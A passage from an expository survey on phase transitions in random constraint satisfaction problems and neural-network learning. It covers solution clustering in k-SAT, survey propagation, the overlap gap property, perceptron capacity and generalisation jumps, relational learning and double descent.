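The theorem does not specify how large k must be, and it does not cover k = 3. For 3-SAT, researchers have proved that the transition sharpens, but not that its location converges. Wilson lists 3.42 and 4.506 as the best proven bounds when he wrote, a wide interval compared with the precision of the numerical estimates. Lundow and Markström (2017), in *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT*, concluded from a large simulation that the threshold is at most 4.262, slightly below the physicists' estimate of 4.267. Their conclusion assumes, without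 proof, that a certain quantity changes in only one direction as n grows. Given the history of fits to small formulas, it is hard to be confident in the third decimal of either estimate.

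## How the set of solutions breaks up, and what algorithms can find

Almost every large random formula below the satisfiability threshold has solutions, usually exponentially many. To understand why programs may still fail to find one, physicists studied how the solutions are arranged. The distance between two assignments is the number of variables on which they differ. When there are few clauses, almost any two solutions are connected by a chain of solutions in which only a few variables change at each step. With more clauses, the solutions separate into clusters. Such chains still connect the solutions within a cluster, but moving between clusters requires changing a sizeable fraction of the variables at once or passing through assignments that violate many clauses.

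### A model that one can solve by hand

*Random subcubes as a toy model for constraint satisfaction problems* (Mora and Zdeborová, 2007) introduces a model that goes through the same stages as SAT but is much simpler to calculate with. The model places 2^((1−α)n) clusters at random among the 2^n assignments instead of using clauses. Raising α removes clusters, much as adding clauses does. Within each cluster, a variable is frozen with probability p, meaning it has the same value in every solution of that cluster, and is otherwise free to take either value. A cluster in which a fraction s of the variables are free therefore contains 2^(sn) solutions.

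When p = 0.8, the average cluster has 20% of its variables free. Clusters with more free variables are rarer, but each holds exponentially more solutions. The number of clusters multiplied by the number of solutions in each is largest at s = 1/3. There are about 2^((0.93−α)n) clusters of that kind, and they contain nearly all the solutions. The same kind of tradeoff determined the state of the magnet.

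Below α = 0.26, the clusters overlap so heavily that they cover almost every assignment. Above this value, which marks the clustering transition, solutions are rare, and a random walk that changes one variable at a time stays in its starting cluster for an exponentially long time. At α = 0.93, the clusters with a third of their variables free run out, and nearly all solutions then sit in a handful of the largest remaining clusters. Physicists call this condensation. There are still many smaller clusters. With 1,000 variables at α = 0.95, there are about 10¹⁵ clusters, but the chance that at least one has a third of its variables free is below one in a million. At α = 1, the last clusters disappear.

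### Clustering, condensation and freezing in k-SAT

In *Gibbs states and the set of solutions of random constraint satisfaction problems*, Krzakala, Montanari and colleagues (2007) located these transitions in real formulas. For 4-SAT, clustering occurs at 9.38 clauses per variable, condensation at 9.547, and the solutions disappear at 9.93. In *Clusters of solutions and replica symmetry breaking in random k-satisfiability*, Montanari, Ricci-Tersenghi and Semerjian (2008) also estimated the number of clauses per variable at which the clusters containing most solutions acquire frozen variables.

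| k | Clustering | Condensation | Freezing | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.86 | 3.86 | – | 4.267 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 9.547 | 9.88 | 9.93 |
| 5 | 19.16 | 20.80 | – | 21.12 |
| 6 | 36.53 | 43.08 | 39.87 | 43.37 |

All these values come from the cavity method, a heuristic that removes a clause or variable from the formula, assumes that its former neighbours are then nearly independent within a cluster, and looks for a self-consistent answer. Mathematicians have proved parts of the picture for long clauses, including the existence of clusters and the location of the satisfiability threshold, but none of the values for 4-SAT.

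Clusters can also exist while holding only a negligible fraction of the solutions. In 4-SAT, the calculation finds clusters from a density of about 8.3, which earlier papers took for the clustering threshold. But up to a density of 9.38, these clusters hold an exponentially small share of the solutions, and most of the rest belong to a single large group.

The order parameter for clustering is a long-range correlation, which measures how well the value of one variable in a random solution can be predicted from the values of variables many clauses away. In 4-SAT, this correlation decays to zero with distance below 9.38 clauses per variable, and at that density it jumps to a value that persists at any distance. In 3-SAT it grows continuously from zero instead, and there is no range of densities in which exponentially many clusters share most of the solutions. Counting solutions does not detect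 the clustering transition, because the logarithm of their number per variable is smooth at 9.38 and first becomes singular at condensation.

A variable can be frozen at true in one cluster and at false in another, whereas the backbone variables of the previous section take the same value in every best assignment. If a search gives a frozen variable the wrong value for a cluster, it rules out every solution in that cluster, however it sets the other variables. As the table shows, clusters can form well before their variables freeze.

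### Survey propagation, message by message

The survey propagation algorithm grew out of this picture. Braunstein, Mézard and Zecchina, in *Survey propagation*, describe it as passing numbers along a network that links each clause to its variables. For example, the clause "a or b or c" sends a number to c.

1. The simplest message is a warning, which is either 0 or 1. It is 1 if other clauses force both a and b to be false, since c must then be true. If the network has no loops, the warnings settle and show whether the formula is satisfiable.

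2. In a formula with many clusters, the same warning can be 1 in some clusters and 0 in others. A survey, η, is the fraction of clusters in which it is 1, an interpretation that *Survey-propagation decimation through distributed local computations* also gives.

3. To update the survey, the program estimates how often other clauses force a to be false. Let F be the product of (1 − η) over the other clauses that need a to be false, and T the same product over those that need it to be true. If the messages are independent, these are the chances that no clause forces a in that direction. The estimate is (1 − F)T / (F + T − FT), where the denominator leaves out the contradictory case in which a must be both true and false. The new survey is this number multiplied by the corresponding number for b.

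4. The program repeats these updates until the surveys settle. It then estimates, for each variable, the share of clusters in which it is frozen at true and the share in which it is frozen at false. It fixes the variable with the largest difference, simplifies the formula and starts again.

5. When all surveys have dropped to zero, no variable is under pressure any more. A local search called WalkSAT, which repeatedly flips a variable in some violated clause, finishes the job.

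Suppose two clauses need a to be false, with surveys of 0.5 and 0.2, and a third needs a to be true, with a survey of 0.3. Then F = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and T = 0.7, and the estimate for a is 0.42/0.82, or about 0.51. If the estimate for b is 0.4, the new survey sent to c is about 0.20.

Braunstein and colleagues tested survey propagation on random 3-SAT formulas with 4.24 clauses per variable. With 100,000 variables, it solved all 50 formulas when they fixed 0.125% of the remaining variables at a time, but only 22% when they fixed 4% at a time. With 25,000 variables, fixing 0.125% at a time solved 60%, so the method did better on larger formulas. *A New Look at Survey Propagation and its Generalizations* notes that local methods such as WalkSAT typically fail on very large formulas this close to the threshold, and that the reasons for survey propagation's success were not fully understood.

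### Why it went further

Krzakala and colleagues found that belief propagation, which ignores clusters, can still solve formulas past the clustering threshold. This was a problem for the usual explanation, that clusters trap local search while survey propagation takes them into account. Belief propagation is related to survey propagation, but it estimates the fraction of all solutions in which each variable is true. They used these estimates to fix variables one by one in 4-SAT formulas. At a density of 9.5, which is past clustering, this found a solution in about 40% of runs, much as it did at 9.0. It failed at 9.7, which is past condensation.

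They explain the difference by how each algorithm weights the solutions. Belief propagation counts every solution equally. After condensation, a few large clusters dominate that count, which makes distant variables strongly dependent and the algorithm's estimates unreliable. Survey propagation instead counts every cluster equally, whatever its size. Exponentially many small clusters still exist, so the dependence between distant variables remains weak in that count. A test at two or three densities is limited evidence, but it shows that clustering alone did not stop belief propagation.

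A search that fixes variables also changes the problem as it goes. In the random-subcube model with p = 0.8, suppose one starts at α = 0.6, far from condensation, and fixes variables using perfect estimates. After a fraction t of the variables, the remaining problem behaves like a fresh one at

(0.6 − 0.263t) / (1 − t).

The procedure reaches the condensation point when 49% of the variables have been fixed, and the point where solutions disappear at 54%. By then only one cluster is left, and any slight error in the estimates makes the procedure fail. *On the probabilistic approach to the random satisfiability problem* describes a similar limit for survey propagation in real formulas. Above a certain density, still below the satisfiability threshold, fixing variables leaves a formula for which the estimated number of clusters is less than one.

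For 3-SAT this limit is close to the satisfiability threshold, but for long clauses it is far below it. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) reports a proof that, for large k, survey propagation that fixes variables step by step fails above about (2^k ln k)/k clauses per variable. The best algorithm with a proven guarantee works up to the same density, to leading order, while solutions exist up to about 2^k ln 2. For k = 20 these formulas give roughly 157,000 and 727,000 clauses per variable. Formulas with long clauses therefore become hard far below the satisfiability threshold, whereas early experiments with short clauses had suggested that the difficulty begins near it.

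### The overlap gap property

Gamarnik's article concerns the overlap gap property, a stricter condition than clustering. A problem has this property if any two sufficiently good solutions are either close together or far apart, never at an intermediate distance. This rules out the small fraction of exceptional solutions that ordinary clustering allows, which might be exactly the ones an algorithm finds.

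Number partitioning shows how such a gap arises. The task is to divide n items with random weights into two groups whose totals are as nearly equal as possible. The best achievable difference is about √n·2^(−n). Call a split good if its difference is below √n·2^(−3n/4). An assignment of items to groups is good with probability of about 2^(−3n/4), and both members of a pair are good with probability of about 2^(−3n/2). There are about 2^(n + H(x)n) pairs that differ in a fraction x of the items, where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). The expected number of good pairs at that distance is therefore

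2^((H(x) − ½)n),

which vanishes for large n when x is below 0.11. If two good splits differ at all, they differ in at least 11% of the items.

The gap rules out stable algorithms, meaning those whose output changes only a little when the input does. Suppose the gap lies between distances ν₁ and ν₂. The proof starts with one random instance and replaces its data piece by piece until the result is independent of the original. It requires the gap to hold for pairs of solutions taken from any two instances along the way, and good solutions of the first and last instances to be at least ν₂ apart. If the algorithm found a good solution to every instance, the distance between its first output and its current one would start at zero and end at ν₂ or more. But if each replacement moves the output by less than ν₂ − ν₁, some output must fall inside the gap, at a distance from the first output where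 no good solution exists. So the algorithm must fail on at least one of the instances.

This argument covers many local and message-passing algorithms, and algorithms that compute their answer from low-degree polynomials in the input. Gamarnik lists cliques and independent sets in random graphs, k-SAT, number partitioning and the lowest-energy states of several spin glasses among the problems with a proven gap. For most of these, the gap begins roughly where known algorithms stop finding solutions. For instance, in a random graph where each pair of N nodes is linked with probability ½, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ N nodes, but nobody knows a fast algorithm that finds one much larger than log₂ N. The gap between pairs of cliques appears only at sizes above about 1.71 log₂ N. To extend the argument down to log₂ N, mathematicians had to consider groups of m solutions and show that no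 group has all its pairwise distances in a forbidden range.

*Sharp Thresholds for the Overlap Gap Property* (Kızıldağ, 2025) shows where this gap for groups begins in k-SAT when clause length grows at least as fast as ln n. For groups of m solutions about equally far apart, the gap has a sharp threshold at a clause density of (2^k ln 2)/m. Such groups exist at every distance until the density passes this threshold, when some distances become impossible. The gap therefore begins at half the satisfiability threshold for m = 2 and at a tenth of it for m = 10. For any fixed m, the gap begins above the algorithmic barrier at (2^k ln k)/k once clauses are long enough, so this version of the argument cannot explain the whole barrier.

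Kızıldağ reports that Guy Bresler and Brice Huang got closer with a less symmetrical version, which they used to prove that low-degree polynomials fail above about 4.9·(2^k ln k)/k. Taken at face value, that bound is below the satisfiability threshold only when k is at least 22, so it doesn't help with 3-SAT or 4-SAT. It also doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that is unstable.

### XORSAT: clusters without difficulty

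XORSAT, the odd-or-even equations from the previous section, shows why that exception matters. Suppose there are n variables and αn random equations, each containing three of the variables. If a variable occurs in only one equation, we can remove that equation, because we can set the variable last to make it true. Repeating this leaves a core in which every variable occurs at least twice. For large n, the core is empty below α = 0.818, where it jumps to about 36% of the variables.

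Changing one core variable breaks at least two equations. Repairing them means changing other variables, which breaks more equations, and the changes normally spread through a sizeable share of the core before all the equations hold again. Each solution of the core therefore has its own cluster, in which the core variables are frozen. At α = 0.85 and n = 1,000, the core has about 511 variables and 468 equations, which gives 2⁴³, or about 10¹³, clusters. The clusters are all the same size, so there is no condensation. They all vanish at α = 0.918. Braunstein and colleagues note that mathematicians have fully confirmed clustering in this problem.

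Gaussian elimination still solves the equations in about n³ steps. It combines equations to remove variables, without moving between neighbouring assignments, so the distances between clusters don't affect it. The overlap gap argument doesn't apply to it either, because it is unstable. For example, if a chain of equations requires a = b, b = c, c = d and so on, and a final equation sets a to true, then changing that last equation to set a to false flips every variable in the chain. Gaussian elimination works on XORSAT because the equations are linear, and nobody has found a similar shortcut for SAT. Still, we can't determine from the geometry alone whether a shortcut exists, and Kızıldağ notes that some other optimisation problems also have both the overlap gap and efficient algorithms.

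### Existing, dominating and being found

There are three separate questions about a good solution: whether it exists, whether most solutions are of its kind, and whether a given procedure reaches one like it. These questions had different answers for the magnet in the first section. Its metastable state exists even though it doesn't have the lowest free energy, and whether the magnet is in that state depends on where it started and how long one waits.

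| Problem | Solutions exist up to | Most solutions lie in separate clusters from | A known procedure works at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-XORSAT | 0.918 | 0.818 | every density below 0.918 |
| 3-SAT | 4.267 | 3.86 | 4.24, in experiments |
| 4-SAT | 9.93 | 9.38 | 9.5, in 40% of runs |
| k-SAT, large k | 2^k ln 2 | (2^k ln k)/k | densities up to (2^k ln k)/k |

Only for long clauses does the place where algorithms stop agree with the clustering threshold, and even there the agreement is between leading terms.

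The symmetric binary perceptron separates the last two questions even more clearly. The task is to choose n signs, each +1 or −1, so that a set of random weighted sums of the signs all stay within fixed limits. At every positive density of constraints, almost every solution is isolated, with no other solution within a distance proportional to n. Finding a typical solution would therefore be very hard. Yet Gamarnik cites experiments in which message passing succeeds on a closely related problem at low densities, and he expects an efficient algorithm for that problem to work for this one too. This is probably because these algorithms do not pick solutions uniformly at random, and instead find ones that make up a tiny fraction of the total.

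## Learning as constraint satisfaction: sudden generalisation in simple networks

The symmetric binary perceptron is a variant of the perceptron, one of the first trainable neural networks, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s. A perceptron with n weights w₁, …, wₙ takes n input numbers, multiplies each by its weight and adds up the results. It answers +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training means looking for weights that give the right answer on every example in a list. An example with inputs x₁, …, xₙ and label y (+1 or −1) requires

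y · (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) > 0,

so each example constrains the weights just as a clause constrains the variables of a SAT formula. The constraint density α is now the number of examples per weight.

Any satisfying assignment solves a SAT formula, but weights that fit the examples can still give wrong answers on new inputs. Physicists therefore studied two versions of the problem. In the storage problem, the labels are random, and the question is whether any weights fit them. In the teacher-student setting, one perceptron (the teacher) supplies the labels, and another (the student) is trained to recover the teacher's rule.

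### Counting the labellings a perceptron can fit

In 1965 Thomas Cover, an engineer, counted how many of the 2^m possible labellings of m inputs a perceptron can reproduce. Call this number C(m, n). The weights define a flat boundary through the origin, with the inputs labelled +1 on one side and those labelled −1 on the other. Now add one more input. Every labelling that was possible before extends to at least one labelling of the larger set. It extends to two if some boundary that produces it can pass exactly through the new input, because a slight tilt then puts that input on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so there are C(m, n − 1) labellings of this kind, and

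C(m + 1, n) = C(m, n) + C(m, n − 1).

Pascal's triangle follows the same rule, so the solution divided by 2^m is the probability that m − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most n − 1 heads. With twice as many inputs as weights (m = 2n), there are 2n − 1 tosses, and getting at most n − 1 heads is as likely as getting at least n. A perceptron of any size can therefore fit exactly half of all labellings at α = 2. With two weights and four inputs, it can fit 8 of 16.

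| Weights | α = 1.8 | α = 2 | α = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.999% | 50% | 0.001% |

The width of the transition shrinks as n^(−1/2), and the curves for all sizes cross at exactly one point. Few phase transitions in learning have a proof this complete and elementary.

Elizabeth Gardner, a physicist in Edinburgh, approached the problem differently in 1988. Instead of counting labellings, she calculated what fraction of all weight settings fits a typical set of random examples. This allowed her to demand that each example be right by a safety margin κ, measured with the weights and inputs scaled to an average square of 1 and the total divided by √n. She used the replica method, a heuristic from the physics of spin glasses that estimates the typical logarithm of a quantity by averaging over several copies of the system. The largest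 α at which a solution exists is

α_c(κ) = 1 / E[(Z + κ)₊²],

where Z is a normal random variable with mean 0 and variance 1, E is an average, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. Without a margin this gives 2, which agrees with Cover, and for κ = 1 it gives 0.52. The solutions form a single connected region that shrinks as examples accumulate, so they never break up into clusters. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, notes that the proofs of Gardner's formula rely on this convexity.

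### The limit for binary weights

The problem becomes much harder if every weight must be +1 or −1. There are 2^n settings, and each fits αn random labels with probability 2^(−αn), so the expected number of solutions is 2^((1−α)n). This rules out storing more than one example per weight. In 1989 the physicists Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard used the replica method to predict a lower limit of about 0.833 examples per weight. The expected number is misleading for much the same reason as in SAT. According to Huang, rare problems whose solutions have an unusual average direction dominate it.

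Mathematicians took more than three decades to come close to a proof. Ding and Sun (2018) proved in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* that solutions exist below the predicted value with a probability that does not vanish. Xu (2019) proved in *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* that the transition sharpens as n grows, and a later extension of this result strengthened Ding and Sun's conclusion to "almost surely". Huang proved that there are no solutions above 0.833. But Ding and Sun's theorem and Huang's each assumed that an explicit function stays below zero, which they had checked only by ordinary numerical calculation. The best upper bound without such a condition was 0.847.

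Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, claims to verify both conditions with interval arithmetic, in which a computer tracks a guaranteed range for every number. The result places the threshold between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, already describe the conditions as verified, but Shmalo warns that nobody has yet reproduced or peer-reviewed the computation. It seems safest to treat the value as very probably right and the proof as unconfirmed.

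Even when solutions exist, they can be hard to find. As in the symmetric version, almost every solution is isolated at every density. Li and Schoenbach studied online algorithms, which set the weights one at a time. For each weight, the algorithm looks at the corresponding input in all the examples and chooses a sign that it can never revise. The best possible online algorithm works up to a density between 0.327 and 0.367, less than half the storage limit. They proved that the chance of such an algorithm finding an isolated solution tends to zero. Once it has chosen all but the last few signs, at most one isolated solution agrees with those choices, so it would have to get every remaining sign right. Online algorithms that succeed must therefore be finding the rare solutions that have others nearby, as physicists had suspected.

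### Learning from a teacher

In the teacher-student setting a solution always exists, because the teacher's own weights fit every example. The order parameter is the overlap R between teacher and student. For binary weights, it is the fraction of weights on which they agree minus the fraction on which they differ. For continuous weights it is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. They disagree on a random input when it falls between their two boundaries, so the generalisation error is

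ε = arccos(R) / π,

which is 50% at R = 0 and zero at R = 1.

Suppose that training picks a student at random from all those that fit the examples. With continuous weights, students with a small error ε occupy a volume whose logarithm per weight is about ln ε plus a constant. Each example eliminates such a student with probability ε, so α examples per weight subtract about αε. The sum ln ε − αε is largest at ε = 1/α. The full replica calculation gives the same inverse law but corrects the constant, to about 0.62/α, so the error is about 3% with 20 examples per weight and half that with 40. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, derived the same inverse law for networks whose training error varies smoothly with continuous weights.

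When the weights are binary, the error instead drops abruptly to zero at about 1.245 examples per weight, as the physicist Géza Györgyi calculated in 1990. A randomly chosen student that fits all the examples still has an error of about 25% just below this point, but just above it the teacher is almost surely the only one that fits.

### Why the error jumps

The jump comes from the same contest between energy and entropy as in the magnet. The number of binary students at overlap R is about exp(n·s(R)), where s is the magnet's entropy with R in place of m. Each survives αn examples with probability (1 − ε)^(αn). The expected number of survivors at overlap R is therefore

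exp(n · [s(R) + α·ln(1 − ε)]).

The bracket reaches zero at α = s(R) / (−ln(1 − ε)), which is roughly the number of examples per weight needed to eliminate all students at that overlap.

| Overlap R | Weights that are wrong | Error on new inputs | Entropy s | Examples per weight to eliminate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 0.562 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 15% | 25% | 0.423 | 1.45 |
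| 0.9 | 5% | 14% | 0.199 | 1.28 |
| 0.98 | 1% | 6% | 0.056 | 0.85 |

The last students to be eliminated have about 15% of their weights wrong. The examples have already ruled out the students that are nearly right, so the student does not approach the teacher gradually. In a network with 10,000 binary weights, for example, a student with one wrong weight disagrees with the teacher on about 0.64% of inputs, or about 80 of 12,500 examples. Binary weights don't allow a smaller error than this, whereas a continuous weight could be off by so little that the student matched the teacher on every example.

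*The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu, 1991) gave the first rigorous proof that the teacher becomes the only student left, for a density of 2.0821. *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Lyuu and Rivin) then showed that the expected number of wrong students vanishes above 1.44797 and grows exponentially below it. This matches the peak in the table. The jump comes at a lower density because the expected number of wrong students again overstates the typical number.

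Counting bits gives another check on the number. Specifying n binary weights takes n bits, and a label provides at most one bit, so identifying the teacher takes at least one example per weight. As the student learns, it can partly predict the next label, which then provides less information. Just below the jump, the replica formula gives about 0.57 bits per new label. The average over the whole training set is about 0.80 bits per label, so identifying the teacher takes about 1/0.80 = 1.25 examples per weight.

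Like the magnet in a reversed field, the student can stay in its old state after a better one has appeared. Sompolinsky and his co-authors described perfect generalisation coexisting with a metastable spin-glass state at intermediate numbers of examples. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, developed the theory for noisy training, in which a temperature T determines how readily the student accepts errors on the examples. When both T and α are large, the free energy per weight, divided by T, has a particularly simple form:

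(α/T)·ε(R) − s(R).

Adding data has the same effect as lowering the temperature, because both raise α/T, the number of examples per weight divided by the temperature. The perfect student has the lowest free energy once α/T passes about 1.7, but a poor state with many wrong weights remains a local minimum until about 2.1. In the replica calculation for training without noise, the poor state disappears at 1.493 examples per weight.

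### Enough data and no known algorithm

Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* that the replica formula is correct for a broad class of single-layer problems. For the binary perceptron, they placed the jump at 1.249, which agrees well with Györgyi's result. They also compared the best achievable error with that of a fast algorithm, generalised approximate message passing (GAMP).

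GAMP keeps an estimate between −1 and +1 for every weight. In each round it uses these estimates to predict the training labels, compares the predictions with the true labels, and corrects the estimates to reduce the differences. An extra term prevents it from counting its own earlier estimates as new evidence. In a very large network, the overlap after a round depends only on the overlap before it, so a single equation describes the whole run. At 1.4 examples per weight, the overlap rises and then stalls with an error of about 15%, although the data already determine the teacher completely. It stalls at the metastable state, and GAMP reaches zero error only when that state disappears at 1.493 examples per weight.

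Barbier and colleagues call the interval from 1.249 to 1.493 a hard phase. They know of no efficient algorithm that does better than GAMP there and conjecture that none exists. The success of Gaussian elimination on XORSAT is a good reason to be cautious about that conjecture. Physicists had earlier found metastable states up to at least 1.628 and speculated that training by random sampling would fail below that value. GAMP succeeds above 1.493, so metastable states that would trap one method need not stop another.

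The "symmetric door" is a harder rule that outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether the total is far from zero or close to it. If the cutoff makes both outputs equally common, the labels look random to any student with less than one example per weight. Each label then provides a full bit of information, and the best possible student goes straight from guessing to perfect generalisation at α = 1, while GAMP needs α = 1.566. Barbier and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on this rule, and it learned only an approximation, using considerably more examples and many more iterations. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Who Builds Big Pictures From Small Details*, Lenka Zdeborová, one of the paper's authors, explains that such thresholds indicate whether it makes sense to look for better algorithms.

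### Hidden layers and specialisation

In a network with a hidden layer, the error can jump even when the weights are continuous. A committee machine consists of several perceptrons, called hidden units, that receive the same input. Its output is their majority vote. Swapping two hidden units does not change the output, so with few examples, each of the student's units resembles the average of all the teacher's units. With more examples, each student unit can align with a particular teacher unit, a change known as specialisation. It doesn't matter which student unit pairs with which teacher unit, much as it didn't matter whether the magnet pointed up or down.

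Schwarze and Hertz's *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* (1993) calculates the generalisation error of committee machines with many hidden units. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of inputs, the error settles at a value above zero. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights, which is much larger, the error drops abruptly at a first-order transition, for both binary and continuous weights. Someone who added data only on the smaller scale would conclude that the network had stopped improving.

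Recent theory covers hidden layers about as wide as the input, which makes the number of weights proportional to the square of the input size. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) describes two phases. With little data, the student recovers only certain combinations of the teacher's weights, and its error is the same whether those weights are binary or follow a bell curve. Above a threshold amount of data, the student begins to recover the weights themselves, and its error falls further.

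Specialisation isn't always possible. If each hidden unit squares its total and several units have equal weight in the output, these units can be mixed by a rotation without changing any answer, so no amount of data can identify them individually. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) predicts that the specialisation transition does occur for other activation functions (the rules that turn a unit's total into its output), with a separate threshold for each size of output weight.

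*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen, 2026) considers a teacher whose features, one for each hidden unit, have very unequal strengths. The student learns the features one after another, each at its own sharp transition, yet the overall error falls smoothly with the number of examples N. The error is proportional to N^(1/(2β) − 1), where β describes how quickly the strengths decline. This power law arises if the j-th feature has strength j^(−β) and the number of learned features grows as N^(1/(2β)), because the squared strengths of the remaining features then add up to an error of this form. With β = 1, a hundred times more data gives ten times as many learned features and a tenth of the error.

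### When testing a rule is itself a constraint problem

A perceptron can check an example by computing one weighted sum, but in relational learning the check may be as hard as SAT. A relational learning program learns rules about objects and the relations between them, such as "a molecule is active if it contains atoms a, b and c, where a is bonded to b, b is bonded to c, and c is charged". To test this rule on a molecule, the program must find three atoms that satisfy all these conditions. *Relational learning* (2000) treats this matching as a constraint satisfaction problem, and Giordana and Saitta (2000) studied its phase transition in *Phase Transitions in Relational Learning*.

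There are 20⁴ = 160,000 ways to assign the 20 objects in an example to a rule's four variables. If each relation holds for a quarter of all pairs of objects, each condition in the rule leaves about a quarter of these assignments. A rule with five conditions then has about 156 matches on average, one with eight has 2.4 and one with nine has 0.6. As rules get longer, they therefore go from matching almost every example to matching almost none. Testing for a match takes the most work between these extremes, and *Phase transitions and relational learning* (Saitta, Giordana and Cornuéjols, 2012) reports that the relational learners of the time typically worked on problems in that range.

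The transition also made it harder for the learners to find good rules. Many of them start with an empty rule and add one condition at a time, choosing the one that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones. At first every candidate rule matches nearly every example, so the scores hardly differ and the choice is almost random. By the time the scores become informative, near the threshold, the rule may already contain several useless conditions.

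Botta, Giordana and colleagues (2003), in *Relational Learning as Search in a Critical Region*, tested three learners on a wide range of artificial problems. All three ended up with rules close to the transition, wherever the true rule lay, and in one region of problems none of them found an accurate rule. Longer rules were sometimes easier to approximate than shorter ones. These systems are small by the standards of physics, and in the counting argument the transition narrows, relative to its position, only as the number of variables grows. But the learners' difficulty doesn't depend on that limit, since it arises whenever most short rules match everything.

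### Which results survive weaker assumptions

The Encyclopedia of Machine Learning points out that a phase transition is a property of an ensemble of problems and cannot be studied in a single instance. The perceptron results concern one kind of ensemble, with random inputs, a teacher of known form and usually a student in equilibrium.

Cover's count makes the weakest assumptions. The labels must be random, but the inputs can be almost anything, provided that no n of them lie on a common plane through the origin. The results for binary weights and for teachers assume that the input numbers are independent. Their exact distribution matters little. For instance, Shmalo notes that inputs of ±1 give the same storage limit as inputs from a bell curve. But these theorems do not cover photographs, because their pixels are far from independent.

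The jump to zero error also depends on a close match between teacher and student. A student with continuous weights learns a binary teacher gradually, because its errors can be arbitrarily small. Barbier and colleagues found that logistic regression, which doesn't assume binary weights, did not reach perfect generalisation near 1.493. If the teacher adds a little random noise to its total before producing its output, examples near the boundary no longer reliably expose a single wrong weight. Barbier and colleagues' conditions for near-exact recovery then fail, and any jump that remains must end above zero error. Seung and colleagues found that simple averages like the one in the table generally predict the wrong learning curve for rules that the student cannot represent.

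Equilibrium is the hardest assumption to justify, since an actual training run may stay in a metastable state indefinitely. The counting bounds partly avoid this problem. Above 1.448 examples per weight, almost surely no wrong student fits the data, so any procedure that fits the data perfectly has found the teacher. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues built a more general theory of this type, whose bounds can show both phase transitions and power laws. These bounds don't guarantee that training will reach a perfect fit, but there is some evidence that it comes close in Nguyen's model. When Nguyen trained students with Adam, a standard gradient method, those with about as many hidden units as there were learnable features came near the optimal error.

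## The point where a network can just fit its data

By Cover's count, a perceptron with continuous weights can fit up to two random labels per weight. Other models have a similar limit, the interpolation threshold, at which they can just fit all their training data. For models with continuous parameters, it is the counterpart of the satisfiability threshold. Experimenters usually fix the number of examples and add parameters, so they start on the side where no solution exists. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the threshold geometrically as the point where parameter settings with zero training error first appear, forming a thin, low-dimensional set.

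Statisticians traditionally advised staying well below this point. A model with too few parameters misses real patterns, and one with too many also fits chance patterns in its training data, so they expected error on new examples to fall and then rise as parameters were added. In many experiments the error does rise as the threshold approaches, but beyond the threshold it falls again. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu and two co-authors proposed this "double descent" as a general description of learning curves. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) lists earlier analyses of the same shape, going back to 1989.

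### Linear regression with 100 examples

Suppose each example has D numerical features, and its label is a weighted sum of them plus random noise with variance σ². A program has n = 100 examples and uses p of the features, chosen at random, so each example gives one equation in p unknown weights. When p is below 100, the program can't satisfy all the equations, so it picks the weights with the smallest total squared error. When p is above 100, infinitely many weights fit exactly, and it picks those with the smallest sum of squares. The threshold is exactly p = n even in small systems, where the SAT threshold is blurred. For example, ten random equations in ten unknowns have a solution, but adding an eleventh equation leaves none.

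Belkin, Hsu and Xu calculated the average squared error on new examples. The noise in the training labels contributes

σ² · p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold, and σ² · n/(p − n − 1) above it.

The last column of the table gives the total error when D = 250, σ² = 0.04 and the squares of the true weights add up to 1. A program that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.04.

| Features used | Contribution of label noise, in units of σ² | Total error |
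|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.70 |
| 90 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 98 | 98 | 64 |
| 102 | 100 | 64 |
| 110 | 11 | 7.3 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| 250 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The middle column leaves out two sources of error. Features that the program doesn't use act like additional noise, which raises the peak. Above the threshold there is also a bias, because the 100 equations determine the weights in only 100 of the p possible directions and the program sets the components in the other directions to zero. On average, it loses a fraction 1 − n/p of the signal in the features it uses. With all 250 features it loses 60%, which accounts for 0.60 of the final error of 0.67. Adding parameters can make the noise contribution arbitrarily small, but it increases this bias.

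The largest model performs best here because each feature is weak and nobody knows in advance which ones matter. Belkin and colleagues also considered a program that adds the most useful features first. Its error was lowest at or below p = n, as the traditional advice suggests.

### Why the error diverges

The divergence appears even with one example and one feature. The fitted weight is the label divided by the feature x, so noise in the label shifts the weight by the noise divided by x. If x is 0.01, noise of 0.2 shifts the weight by 20. A feature that follows a bell curve comes close to zero often enough to make the average of 1/x² infinite.

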